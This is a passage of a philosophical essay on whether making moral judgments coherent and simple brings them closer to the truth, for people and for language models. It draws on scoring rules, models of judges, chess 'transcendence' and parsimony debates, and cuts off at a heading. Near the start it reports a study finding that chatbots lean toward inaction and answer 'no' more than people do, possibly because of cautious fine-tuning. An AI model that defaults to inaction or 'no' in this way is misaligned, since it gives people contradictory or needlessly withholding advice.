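*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, PNAS, 2025) compared how samples of Americans and models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded to moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning they leaned further towards doing nothing, even when acting would have had better consequences. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, a tendency the human participants did not show. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

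The bias towards "no" produces contradictions. Suppose a woman asks a model whether she should report a colleague's fraud, and then whether she should keep quiet about it. If the model answers "no" both times, it has given her opposite advice about one decision. The model could give these same two answers every time, so asking either question again a week later would not reveal the problem.

This kind of inconsistency needs a different remedy from noise. Suppose a model departs from its usual verdict at random in 14% of its answers, as some kidney participants did on divisive pairs. Taking the majority of five independent answers would reduce the departures to about 2%, but it wouldn't reduce the bias towards "no", because all five answers would share it. Asking each question both ways would expose the bias, and a rule against accepting both answers, like the pairwise rules in Internal Coherence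 Maximization, could remove the contradiction, though it wouldn't determine whether to report the colleague.

Omission bias is harder to deal with because it need not involve a contradiction. A model that preferred inaction in every dilemma, however it was worded, would be more consistent than most people. Whether that preference is a systematic error depends on whether the difference between acting and refraining matters morally, which consistency tests cannot show.

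Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably arise during fine-tuning. If so, a model could learn a fairly coherent set of verdicts from text and then lose some of that coherence when a company trains it to be a cautious assistant.

### The missing comparison

The 18% rate of conflicting pairs isn't directly comparable with Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's finding that 14% of people's ratings crossed from "should" to "should not" or back within a week. The two studies counted different things, and their participants saw the same dilemmas with new names, whereas the models saw prompts that argued for different sides.

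A fair comparison would give a model the same six dilemmas on the same seven-point scale, change only the names, and count how often its ratings cross the midpoint. Researchers would need to sample several answers at the settings people actually use, because a model set to choose its most likely answer could look more consistent than it is in ordinary use. They would also need to give people and models the same heavier rewordings, since a model might be consistent when only the names change but not when more of the wording does. None of the studies described here made this comparison, and none tested the leading commercial models of 2026.

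## When does removing inconsistency bring judgments closer to the truth?

People and models don't necessarily become more accurate when they stop contradicting themselves. Consistency is certain to bring their judgments closer to the truth only if the truth obeys the rule that the judgments broke and they revise the judgments in the right proportions. Otherwise, consistency helps mainly by removing noise. Psychologists have measured how much it helps in fields such as medicine and lending, where later events show who was right.

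### An improvement that doesn't depend on the answer

Suppose a woman is 70% confident that a particular lie was wrong and 50% confident that it was not wrong. Exactly one claim is true, so the two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. Bruno de Finetti showed that she can make them more accurate without learning anything more about the lie. His measure of error gives a true claim the value 1 and a false claim the value 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and her confidence. If she lowers her figures to 60% and 40%, her error falls by 0.02 whichever claim is true.

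| | Error at 0.7 and 0.5 | Error at 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The lie was wrong | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| The lie was not wrong | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

De Finetti presented the error as a fine, so that an incoherent person loses money needlessly. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argues that if the fine measures inaccuracy instead, anyone who wants accurate beliefs has a reason to obey the laws of probability, even with no money at stake. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, objects that two of Joyce's axioms for measuring inaccuracy are implausible, and that the argument fails without them.

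In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) rely less on any one measure, because they prove the result for every continuous proper scoring rule. Such a rule is a penalty that a person can expect to minimise only by stating her real confidence. Under any of these rules, each incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every possible case, and no coherent set can be beaten in this way. A critic can still ask why inaccuracy should be measured by a proper scoring rule. The proof covers a finite list of claims, and *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) extends the approach to infinite lists.

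The figures 0.6 and 0.4 come from geometry. Plot the woman's confidence in A along one axis and her confidence in not-A along the other. The truth is either the point (1, 0) or the point (0, 1), and the pairs that add up to 1 lie on the line between them. This line is the convex hull of the possible truths, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. The nearest point on it to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4). The shortest path meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance to either end shrinks by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. For longer lists of claims, Predd and colleagues use the inequality

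d(truth, new) ≤ d(truth, old) − d(new, old)

where d is the squared distance, or its counterpart under another scoring rule. The inequality holds for every point in the hull, so the guarantee requires the truth to be in the set onto which she moves her judgments.

The same method can settle a case that the account of reflective equilibrium in terms of confidence left open. In that case, a man was 60% sure that lying is always wrong but only 5% sure that his neighbour's lie was wrong, even though the first claim implies the second. The nearest coherent position is 32.5% confidence in both claims. Moving to it lowers his total error by at least 0.15, whatever the truth about lying is.

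But the guarantee covers only the combined accuracy of the two opinions. If the neighbour did nothing wrong, the man's opinion of him has become less accurate, while his opinion of the rule has improved by more. How far each figure moves also depends on the scoring rule. A logarithmic penalty, which rises much more steeply for confident mistakes, would take both figures to about 22%, closer to his firm verdict about the neighbour. Someone has to choose the penalty, much as someone had to choose the weights in the formal model.

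Not every consistent position is an improvement. If the woman keeps 0.7 for A and lowers not-A to 0.3, her error drops to 0.18 if the lie was wrong but rises to 0.98 if it wasn't. To be sure of improving, she has to pick a coherent pair in which A is between about 0.588 and 0.608. Giving up one of two clashing judgments outright, as people often do in reflective equilibrium, can therefore increase error. Someone who fully accepts both A and not-A has an error of 1. Dropping the false one lowers her error to 0, and dropping the true one raises it to 2, so she gains on average only if she is more likely than not to choose correctly.

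### When the rule is false

The laws of probability hold whatever the moral truth is, but a designer may impose other rules that hold only for some possible moral truths. Suppose permissibility comes in degrees from 0 to 1, and giving a kidney to the older of two patients is permissible to degree 0.8 if the older patient has waited years longer and 0.2 if not. A doctor judges the two cases at 0.8 and 0.3, so her squared error is 0.1² = 0.01.

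The designer has no record of waiting times, so assumes the cases are alike and requires the same figure for both. The single figure closest to the doctor's two judgments is 0.55. Using it raises the squared error to 0.25² + 0.35² = 0.185, more than 18 times what it was before. The doctor's judgments were coherent until the designer added a false rule, which excludes the true values, (0.8, 0.2), because they aren't equal.

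A rule can still help without being exactly true. Replacing two judgments with their average reduces the squared error whenever the true gap between the cases is less than half the gap between the judgments, or runs in the opposite direction. The doctor's judgments were 0.5 apart and the true figures 0.6 apart, so averaging increased her error. If the true figures had been 0.6 and 0.5, averaging would have reduced her squared error from 0.08 to 0.005, even though the cases differ slightly. A compact model can therefore gain accuracy from a roughly correct principle if the judgments are noisy enough.

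Some inconsistencies are safer to remove than others. The woman who gave opposite verdicts about the surgeon a week apart was judging one act, which has one correct answer. If she rated it 0.9 permissible the first time and 0.3 the second, replacing both ratings with their average, 0.6, reduces her total squared error by 0.18, whatever the correct rating is. The same is true when one case is described in two ways. Removing an inconsistency between different cases, such as the two bribes, is less safe because the rule that they deserve the same verdict may be false.

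Removing inconsistency can also move judgments further from the truth when obligations conflict. If Bernard Williams is right that two conflicting obligations can both be real, Mary may be obliged to be at the airport and also obliged to be at the gym, and the correct confidence in each obligation is 1. Suppose a model gives each a confidence of 0.9, but a designer who thinks exactly one can be real makes the two confidences add up to 1. Each then falls to 0.5, and the total squared error rises from 0.02 to 0.5.

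### Models of judges

In some fields, researchers can compare judgments with a known outcome. Psychologists have asked doctors, lenders and teachers to predict heart disease, bankruptcy or test scores from a list of measurements. They then fitted a linear equation to each judge's predictions, not to the outcomes, and compared both the judge's and the equation's predictions with what happened. The equation's predictions are often more accurate than the judge's.

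Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when removing inconsistency should make judgments more accurate. He looked for this effect in the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had used a personality test to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Models of the psychologists' judgments were generally more accurate than the psychologists themselves, even when he built the models on a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

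Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, the judges' predictions correlated with the outcome at 0.55, and the models of the judges at 0.64. Their analysis uses an equation that splits a judge's accuracy, r, into parts:

r = G·E·S + C·√((1 − E²)(1 − S²))

- E is how well any linear equation can predict the outcome from the cues (0.79 on average).
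- S is how consistently the judge follows her own linear policy (0.80).
- G is how closely her policy matches the best linear policy (0.81).
- C is how far her departures from her policy track what the best linear policy misses (0.05).

A model of the judge follows her policy perfectly, so S equals 1 and accuracy is G·E, or about 0.64. The model loses anything she knew that isn't in the equation, such as what a doctor notices in a patient's manner. With the other averages held fixed, C would have to exceed about 0.35 for this knowledge to add more accuracy than her inconsistency removes. C averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from this equation, and they note that a proper test needs new cases.

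The model also keeps the judge's biases because they are part of her policy, and these biases lower G. If a loan officer usually marks down applicants with foreign surnames, and surname is one of the model's cues, the model will mark them down even on days when she would have overlooked the name.

The gain is larger when outcomes are predictable and the judges are inconsistent, inexperienced or unable to learn from practice. It is smaller when judges have to find the cues themselves, or when the cues overlap so that one can substitute for another.

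Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, and found a gain in 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. Correcting 31 of the studies for measurement error and similar problems raised the estimate to 0.23.

The models' average gain over the judges was 0.08 when accuracy meant matching an objective outcome, such as bankruptcy, but 0.03 when it meant matching another person's judgment, such as a physician's rating. Moral verdicts seem closer to the second kind of task. Only four tasks were of that kind, and the 95% confidence interval for their average gain runs from −0.19 to 0.25, so the models may have done worse than the judges on them.

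Preserving a good policy and removing the noise, the usual explanation for these gains, can't fully account for them, because Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that even linear models with random weights beat real judges. His later paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), discusses models that give every cue the same weight. In such models, people choose the cues and the direction in which each one counts, and the exact weights matter much less than one would expect.

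People largely agree on these contributions when predicting bankruptcy, where more debt is a bad sign, but they often disagree about them in ethics. If two people disagree about whether a criminal record should count against a kidney patient, a method that needs that question already settled won't help them.

### Models that surpass the people they learn from

A model trained on many people's decisions can average out both the differences between people and each person's occasional lapses. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, where higher ratings mean stronger players. The training data contained only moves and results, not the rules or board positions. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone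 in their training data, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

The improvement depended on the temperature at which the model chose its moves. At normal temperature, a model that has learned its data perfectly plays each move as often as the players did. Under the simplifying assumption that each player is equally likely to supply any example, Zhang and colleagues prove that this model's expected result is an average of the players' results, so it can't exceed the best player's. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the most common move, in effect taking a majority vote. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on players rated up to 1000 raised the share of moves that a strong chess program ranked best from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions, which fits the idea that weaker players play reasonably until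 they blunder.

The researchers suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like a 1500 player with added noise, but the same relation doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. Moves in the 1500 data were less varied, which fits this explanation but doesn't by itself rule out others. They claim only to have removed errors, not to have produced ideas that no player had.

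*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this denoising from two other ways a model can surpass its sources. The researchers tested all three on a language model trained on paragraphs by simulated experts. The paragraphs described an invented world, so the researchers knew every true answer.

- Denoising requires errors that don't coincide. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly.
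- Selection lets a model draw on whoever knows the subject. It works even when most people share a misconception, but only if the experts write about a subject more often than the people who are wrong about it.
- Generalisation combines facts that no single expert knows together. It requires a common structure that is simpler to learn than a list of separate answers.

The last of these is the most attractive for ethics. If one writer knew that causing needless pain is wrong and another knew that lobsters feel pain, a model could conclude that boiling lobsters alive is wrong, even if neither writer had considered it. But it would combine a false principle with a true fact just as readily. Selection is doubtful because people may write most about the moral questions that make them angriest, and nobody has shown that they judge those questions best.

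Denoising by majority vote works when judges are right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. If five people each judge a case correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than any one of them. If each is right only 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority does worse than any one of them and is right about 32% of the time. Random errors tend to be independent, but errors caused by a prejudice that most of the judges share are not.

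### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers have studied the same conditions through the example of witnesses. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), ask whether several reports are more likely to be true if they fit together. They are if the reports are at least partly independent and each has some credibility of its own.

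Suppose a claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and a witness asserts it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. After one witness asserts the claim, its probability is 60%. A second, independent witness who agrees raises the probability to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, and ten such witnesses in total raise it to 98%. If the second witness copies the first, the probability stays at 60%. If she copies half the time and otherwise judges for herself, it rises to 63%. Witnesses who would assert the claim equally often whether or not it was true leave the probability at 50%, however many of them agree.

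Even when witnesses are independent and credible, coherence alone isn't a reliable guide to the truth. Both books contain a proof that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable. Bovens and Hartmann show that for some pairs of sets, which one is more probable depends on how reliable the witnesses are, and a measure of coherence doesn't include their reliability.

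These results mean that the moral verdicts of a thousand writers who repeat one religious or political teaching provide little more evidence than the verdict of one such writer. Labels from Internal Coherence Maximization are even less independent, because they all come from one pretrained model. Their agreement adds little to whatever evidence the model's training text already contained.

### What could stand in for the answer in ethics

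Some philosophers, called constructivists, think a moral judgment is correct if it would survive ideal reflection, so coherence is part of what makes it correct and not merely evidence for it. If they are right, we need not worry that a person's reflective equilibrium misses some independent truth. But this doesn't show that a model's most coherent labels match the judgments that person would reach by reflecting. If different people would reach different equilibria, we also have to decide whose equilibrium determines what is correct.

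People who want an external test of moral judgments can get a partial one by checking the factual beliefs behind them. A doctor may believe that telling patients they are dying shortens their lives, and therefore think it wrong to tell them. Researchers can check that belief. If coherence pressure made a model's factual assumptions more accurate, its moral judgments would probably improve as well. The test is only partial because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what to do.

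Another option is the person's own judgment under better conditions. Researchers could ask her about a case many times and see whether a model trained on a few of her answers predicts her usual one. This would measure how well the model removes noise, but it would not detect a prejudice she holds consistently. Better conditions are also hard to define. Giving people more time may not be enough, since participants in the kidney study took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice.

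Researchers could also hold back verdicts that nearly everyone is sure of, such as that torturing someone for fun is wrong. They would make a model coherent on disputed cases only, then check whether it agreed with the hidden verdicts more or less often than before. If it agreed less often, coherence pressure would probably be making its judgments less accurate. More agreement would be weaker evidence that the pressure was helping, because easy cases may not resemble disputed ones. The test would also penalise a model for correcting a widely shared mistake, as the Norm Bank would.

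Using only verdicts on which otherwise opposed moral traditions agree could reduce the risk of shared errors, since those traditions are closer to being independent sources of evidence. But even they may not be fully independent. If people everywhere favour their relatives over strangers, that may be because it is right or because evolution gave them all the same feelings.

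## Is simplicity a sign of truth in ethics?

Simplicity is a sign of truth when it keeps a theory from fitting random mistakes, and moral judgments contain random mistakes. But a prejudice can be as simple as the truth, and morality may be complicated. Anyone who prefers simple moral theories therefore needs a further reason to expect the true one to be simple.

### The curve-fitting argument

The argument for simplicity has three steps:

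1. Some of our moral verdicts are mistaken.
2. People can adjust a flexible theory, one with many exceptions or weights, until it fits the mistaken verdicts as well as the correct ones.
3. So a simpler theory that fits nearly as well is more likely to be right about cases nobody has judged yet.

The reasoning comes from statistics. A scientist with 20 measurements can draw a wiggly curve through every point or a straight line that passes near most of them. If the errors are random and the true relation is close to a line, the wiggly curve will follow the errors and usually predict the next point worse. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, explained to philosophers a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that corrects for this:

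estimated accuracy on new data = (log L − k) / N

Here N is the number of observations, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the probability the theory gives to the observations when its parameters are set to their best-fitting values. With natural logarithms and plenty of data, an irrelevant parameter raises log L by about a half on average, because it fits some of the noise. It also lowers the log probability of a new data set of the same size by about a half on average. Subtracting 1 for each parameter corrects for both effects.

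Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, applied curve fitting to ethics, with moral intuitions as the data. The more error we expect in our intuitions, the less closely our theory should follow them. He recommends judging a theory by whole classes of verdicts it gets right or wrong, rather than rejecting it because of a few counterexamples.

There is a good case for tolerating some conflict between a principle and people's verdicts. Suppose a true principle faces 20 test cases, and people misjudge each one independently with a probability of 5%. There is a 64% chance that at least one verdict will seem to refute the principle. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, argues that whether intuitions are good enough evidence depends on what we infer from them. Verdicts with a 5% error rate are good enough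 for estimating a general tendency, but a single one is not enough to refute a principle.

The right amount of tolerance depends on the error rate. For four lies, we can compare the strict rule that lying is always wrong with a flexible theory under which all 16 combinations of wrong and not wrong are equally likely. The table shows which theory makes a person's verdicts more probable, and by what factor.

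| Verdicts against the strict rule | If 10% of verdicts are mistaken | If 1% are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| None | Strict rule, 10.5 | Strict rule, 15.4 |
| One | Strict rule, 1.2 | Flexible theory, 6.4 |
| Two | Flexible theory, 7.7 | Flexible theory, 638 |

If she initially thought the two theories equally likely and makes mistakes 10% of the time, she should still slightly prefer the strict rule after one contrary verdict. If she makes mistakes only 1% of the time, the same verdict is strong evidence against the rule.

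The usual defence of using probabilities here is that they describe a person's uncertainty about the strict rule. A defence is needed because many philosophers regard basic moral truths as necessary, as Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) point out in their handbook chapter *Reflective Equilibrium*. That would make the probability of the rule itself either 1 or 0, whatever anyone's verdicts are.

### Noise or bias

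Akaike's formula estimates how well a theory will predict more data from the same source. If the data are a woman's moral verdicts, it estimates how well the theory will predict her next verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. A good score is evidence of moral truth only if her errors cancel out on average.

McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, argues that the scientific case for simplicity doesn't carry over to ethics. Scientists have good reason to avoid complex models because such models tend to fit noise. But when philosophers' intuitions are unreliable, he argues, the cause is typically systematic bias, which parsimony doesn't reduce.

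For example, suppose that everyone gives the suffering of foreigners half the weight it deserves. The theory "a foreigner's suffering counts for half" fits all their verdicts with only one adjustable number. The theory "everyone's suffering counts equally" has no adjustable numbers, which gives it an advantage of 1 in Akaike's formula. But it fits the verdicts worse, and this disadvantage grows with every verdict added, so with enough data the biased theory scores better.

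Moral verdicts probably contain more noise than McIntyre's argument suggests, since many people reverse some of theirs within a week. But researchers can remove much of this noise without preferring simple theories, by asking people several times and averaging their answers. The verdicts that philosophers argue about have often survived decades of reconsideration, so they are less likely to be careless mistakes. A preference for simplicity therefore helps most with a large collection of hurried labels and least with firm, widely shared verdicts. Yet a compact model would have to overrule some of those firm verdicts to correct a common prejudice.

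In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton is similarly cautious about simplicity in science. He argues that methods such as Akaike's solve the specific problem of finding a relation behind random noise and don't support a universal principle of parsimony.

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, gives an argument for simplicity that doesn't involve noise. It concerns the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which most philosophers reject because of Gettier cases, in which a justified belief is true only by luck. For instance, a man reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Weatherson suggests that the intuition that the man doesn't know the time may be wrong, because respecting it would mean giving up a simple and largely successful theory for a complicated one. He argues that how people use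 a word leaves its meaning partly open, and that the word may refer to the most natural property that roughly fits their use, even if some of their verdicts don't match.

If "wrong" works like this, a simple theory could be true even if it conflicts with firm moral judgments. But "wrong" might not refer to any single natural property, and the argument allows only a limited number of exceptions. Weatherson thinks a theory that conflicts with virtually all our intuitions is false.

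### Do the reasons for parsimony carry over?

Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, reviews four explanations of why scientists should prefer theories that posit fewer things. He argues that none of them supports either of two well-known uses of parsimony in philosophy, the case that the mind is physical and the case against universals such as redness. He doesn't discuss ethics, where some of the explanations give parsimony more support.

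The first explanation is that scientists prefer simple theories and have been very successful, so the preference probably leads towards truth. Moral philosophers have no comparable record of confirmed predictions.

Another explanation is that complexity has a lower limit but no upper one. A moral theory could have one basic duty, or two, or any higher number. Because the probabilities of all these options must add up to 1, they must shrink towards zero as the number grows. This explanation fits ethics better than it fits Huemer's own examples, since the question of how mind and body are related has only a few possible answers. But the probabilities can rise before they fall, so a person can coherently think that seven basic duties are more likely than one, though Huemer says that a peak at a particular number may look arbitrary.

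A given complex theory may also be less probable than a given simple one, because there are more complex theories. Suppose there are ten candidate duties, and the true theory is equally likely to contain one, two or three of them. There are 10 possible theories with one duty, 45 with two and 120 with three. If theories with the same number of duties are equally likely, each one-duty theory has a probability of 1 in 30, and each three-duty theory has a probability of 1 in 360.

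| Duties in the theory | Number of possible theories | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 3.3% |
| Two | 45 | 0.74% |
| Three | 120 | 0.28% |

Each theory with a single duty is 12 times as probable as each theory with three, but the probability that there is more than one duty is still two thirds. This reasoning favors utilitarianism over any particular list of three duties, but it doesn't support the claim that morality has only one duty.

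Huemer finds the fourth explanation the most promising. Simple theories usually allow fewer possible observations, so they gain more support when the observations fit. If your lamp and computer go off at the same moment, that is evidence for a power cut, because a power cut would have to affect both at once, whereas two separate faults could have happened at any time. If you come home after six months and find both off, you can't tell whether they went off together, so the simplicity of the power-cut theory no longer matters.

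On this account, a simple moral theory gains support only when people's verdicts agree with its risky implications. The simplest forms of utilitarianism imply that a surgeon should kill one healthy patient if his organs would save five others and killing him would have no other bad effects. Most people think the killing would be wrong. A utilitarian can say they are mistaken, but cannot count the case as a successful prediction.

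Philosophers still disagree about how widely appeals to parsimony are justified. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, defends some appeals to simplicity in philosophy. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, is more skeptical of parsimony than Huemer and denies that, other things being equal, the more parsimonious of two theories is more probable.

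In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers accepts that ethicists risk fitting their theories to bad verdicts, but would use simplicity only to choose between theories that are equal in every other relevant way. Powers also doubts that ethicists have enough good verdicts to set some aside for testing. This is less of a problem for researchers with thousands of labels.

### Simple in which language?

How simple a theory is depends on the words available to state it. Powers discusses Kant's principle that we should treat humanity, in every person, as an end and never merely as a means. The principle makes no exception for women, yet Kant accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. A theory that combines the principle with this view needs an extra parameter, which has little support beyond the fact that people around Kant found unequal marriage unremarkable. Powers suggests that such an ad hoc addition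 could alert a philosopher to a problem even if he saw nothing wrong with the inequality.

Whether a simplicity test can detect a prejudice depends on what words like "person" mean. In a society that used "person" only for free men, "treat every person as an end" would exclude women. That rule would be as short as Kant's principle, and including women would take extra words, so a simplicity test in that language would favour the prejudice.

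Computer scientists can limit this problem but not remove it. The shortest descriptions of the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This difference becomes relatively small with enough data. But if two moral theories disagree about only a few hundred recorded verdicts, the choice of language can determine which theory has the shorter description. Pretraining raises the same problem, because it can make a distinction easy for a network to use even if the distinction has no moral importance.

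Counting adjustable parameters has a similar weakness. Someone can find the curve that best fits the data and then present it as a theory with nothing left to adjust, which avoids the penalty for adjustable parameters. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (2022) argues that weighing fit against simplicity works only for models that we have some reason besides the current data to consider. This resembles Daniels's requirement in ethics that background theories have support of their own.

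### More than one duty

W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that we have several basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming people. He imagined that keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. If producing good were our only duty, we would have to break the promise. Ross thought this conclusion was obviously wrong, and he argued that it matters more for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple.

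The curve-fitting argument seems to count against Ross. He gives no formula for weighing the duties when they conflict, so his theory is compatible with nearly any verdict about a hard case and gains little support when it fits one. But he thought that each duty was self-evident to anyone who reflected on it enough, and he didn't arrive at the duties by looking for the best fit to a set of verdicts. If he was right, we have direct evidence that morality has several parts, and a single principle that fits our verdicts nearly as well would still be false.

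A theory with several duties can still be fairly compact if each consideration always has the same weight. Shelly Kagan disputes that weights are constant in this way in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988). Philosophers often compare two cases that differ only in one feature, such as whether an agent kills or lets someone die. They infer that the feature matters in general if the verdicts differ, and that it never matters if the verdicts are the same. Kagan argues that a feature's effect may depend on the case's other features. Killing may be worse than letting die in most situations but no worse when the person who dies is a murderous attacker.

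The standard model in the kidney study gives each feature one weight and adds up the results, which is valid only under the assumption Kagan rejects. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to illustrate the problem. Someone who likes pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes separately may find them disgusting together, and 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads. With 30 moral features, each present or absent, an additive theory needs 30 weights, but a theory that lets features combine in any way needs a separate value for each of about a billion combinations, which is too many for anyone to learn from examples.

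But an intermediate theory that also has a weight for every pair of features needs only 465 numbers, which a learner might estimate from many thousands of verdicts. So Kagan's argument is a reason to allow for interactions between features, but it doesn't show that compact models must fail.

### Particularism and learning from examples

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Ross or Kagan. He defends particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles and that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. For example, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it, but if I find out that you stole it from a library, I may have no reason at all to give it back to you.

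A defender of principles can put the exception into the rule and say that we should return borrowed things to their rightful owners. Dancy would expect further exceptions, such as an owner who plans to use the thing to hurt someone. If the exceptions never end, no finite list of principles captures morality, and a compact model will be wrong in some cases no matter how much data it is trained on.

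Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) with an argument about learning:

1. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples and then apply it to new cases.
2. They could not do this unless right acts had something in common, in terms of their ordinary, non-moral features, that people could pick up from the examples.
3. So there is a pattern in right acts, and particularism is false if it denies this.

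Dancy suggested that neural networks could explain how people sort cases without relying on principles. Guarini questions this in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, where he presents networks that classify moral cases. He also doubts that Dancy's view can explain why some cases seem more alike than others when people argue by analogy. He uses the idea of a surveyable standard, one short and simple enough for a person to take in. Such a standard might be only that killing counts against an act, which doesn't settle the verdict but describes one way cases can be similar.

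A trained network seems to support Jackson, Pettit and Smith on one point. Its parameters are a finite rule that assigns a verdict to every input, so it has a pattern in their sense. But Delphi's rule has 11 billion parameters, too many for anyone to survey. The argument from learning therefore leaves open whether the pattern is simple enough to state as a few principles. The argument is also about how people learn to use the word "right", and in a prejudiced society the pattern they learn may include the prejudice.

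### Coherent fictions

Even a simple theory that fits nearly all of a person's moral verdicts may describe only what she believes. Critics of reflective equilibrium have long worried that its results could be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, coherent fiction. Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that no one had given a reason to think a person's initial confidence in a moral belief reflects how credible it is. Peter Singer suggested in 1974 that our particular moral judgments probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped groups survive. He thought it might be better to ignore them and start from principles as close to self-evident as possible. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagine someone who starts with the considered judgment that he ought to kill people at random, follows reflective equilibrium faithfully, and still believes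 it at the end.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply to Kelly and McGrath that one terrible judgment would usually conflict with the man's other judgments, so he would give it up. To keep it, he would need a whole set of terrible judgments, and probably strange background theories too. That makes the case less likely, but slave-owning societies had moral outlooks in which many beliefs supported one another.

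Many defenders of reflective equilibrium now answer Brandt by accepting part of his point. They hold that our considered judgments have some initial credibility, which coherence then increases, just as agreement strengthens the testimony of witnesses who are at least slightly reliable. Ralph Wedgwood argues that nobody could have moral concepts without some reliable intuitions about how to apply them. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think some version of this view is the best form of reflective equilibrium. They accept that, on this view, a person may wrongly believe her starting judgments are reliable, in which case her coherent beliefs would lack justification without her knowing it.

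Another reply is that Singer's criticism is itself an example of wide reflective equilibrium. He uses a background theory about where our judgments come from, along with moral premises, to argue that we should give some of them up. David Enoch observes that evolution may have led us to value survival, but survival does seem to be good, so an evolutionary origin doesn't show that a belief is mistaken. Kauppinen and Hirvelä find this convincing as an answer to wholesale scepticism. They also note that it has limits, because someone who doesn't know that disgust affects her judgments has no reason to correct for it.

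A network trained only on labels is in that person's position. It has no information about which labels came from disgust, so the credibility of its theory depends on the people who supplied the labels.

### What moral truth would have to be like

Realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist such as David Brink, coherence can be evidence of moral truth, but it isn't what makes a judgment true. A realist who also favours simple theories needs a reason to expect moral reality to be simple. Powers notes that most ethicists are looking for universal moral laws without exceptions, but such a law could be extremely long. A law about lying, for example, might have no exceptions only because every relevant qualification is already written into it.

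Constructivists such as Sharon Street (2006) think coherence helps to make a judgment correct, rather than only being evidence that it is. Kauppinen and Hirvelä object that the wrongness of torture doesn't seem to depend on anyone's beliefs, and that on this view torture might be wrong for one person but not for another whose beliefs cohere differently. A constructivist can accept that result or argue that ideal reflection would bring people's judgments closer together.

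Constructivism doesn't by itself favour simplicity, because a long list of unrelated verdicts can be free of contradictions. The constructivist still has to decide whether ideal reflection includes a preference for fewer principles, and how strong that preference should be. There may be practical reasons for one, since citizens can more easily learn a short set of public rules and check whether officials follow them. But these are reasons for simple laws, and they don't obviously apply to a private judgment about whether a neighbour was right to lie.

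On a constructivist view that ties correctness to a person's own reflection, a compact model could correctly overrule her verdict about the neighbour, but only if she would give it up herself after considering the reasons for and against it. The brevity of the model's theory is at most one of those reasons.

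## Would a coherent model keep the difference between the switch and the footbridge?

A coherent model would keep judging the switch and the footbridge differently if it had a feature that separated the two cases and also explained enough verdicts about other cases. Without such a feature, it would either judge the two alike or memorise one as an exception. Philosophers disagree about whether the difference is a moral insight or a mistake, so it isn't obvious which outcome we should want.

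### The three cases

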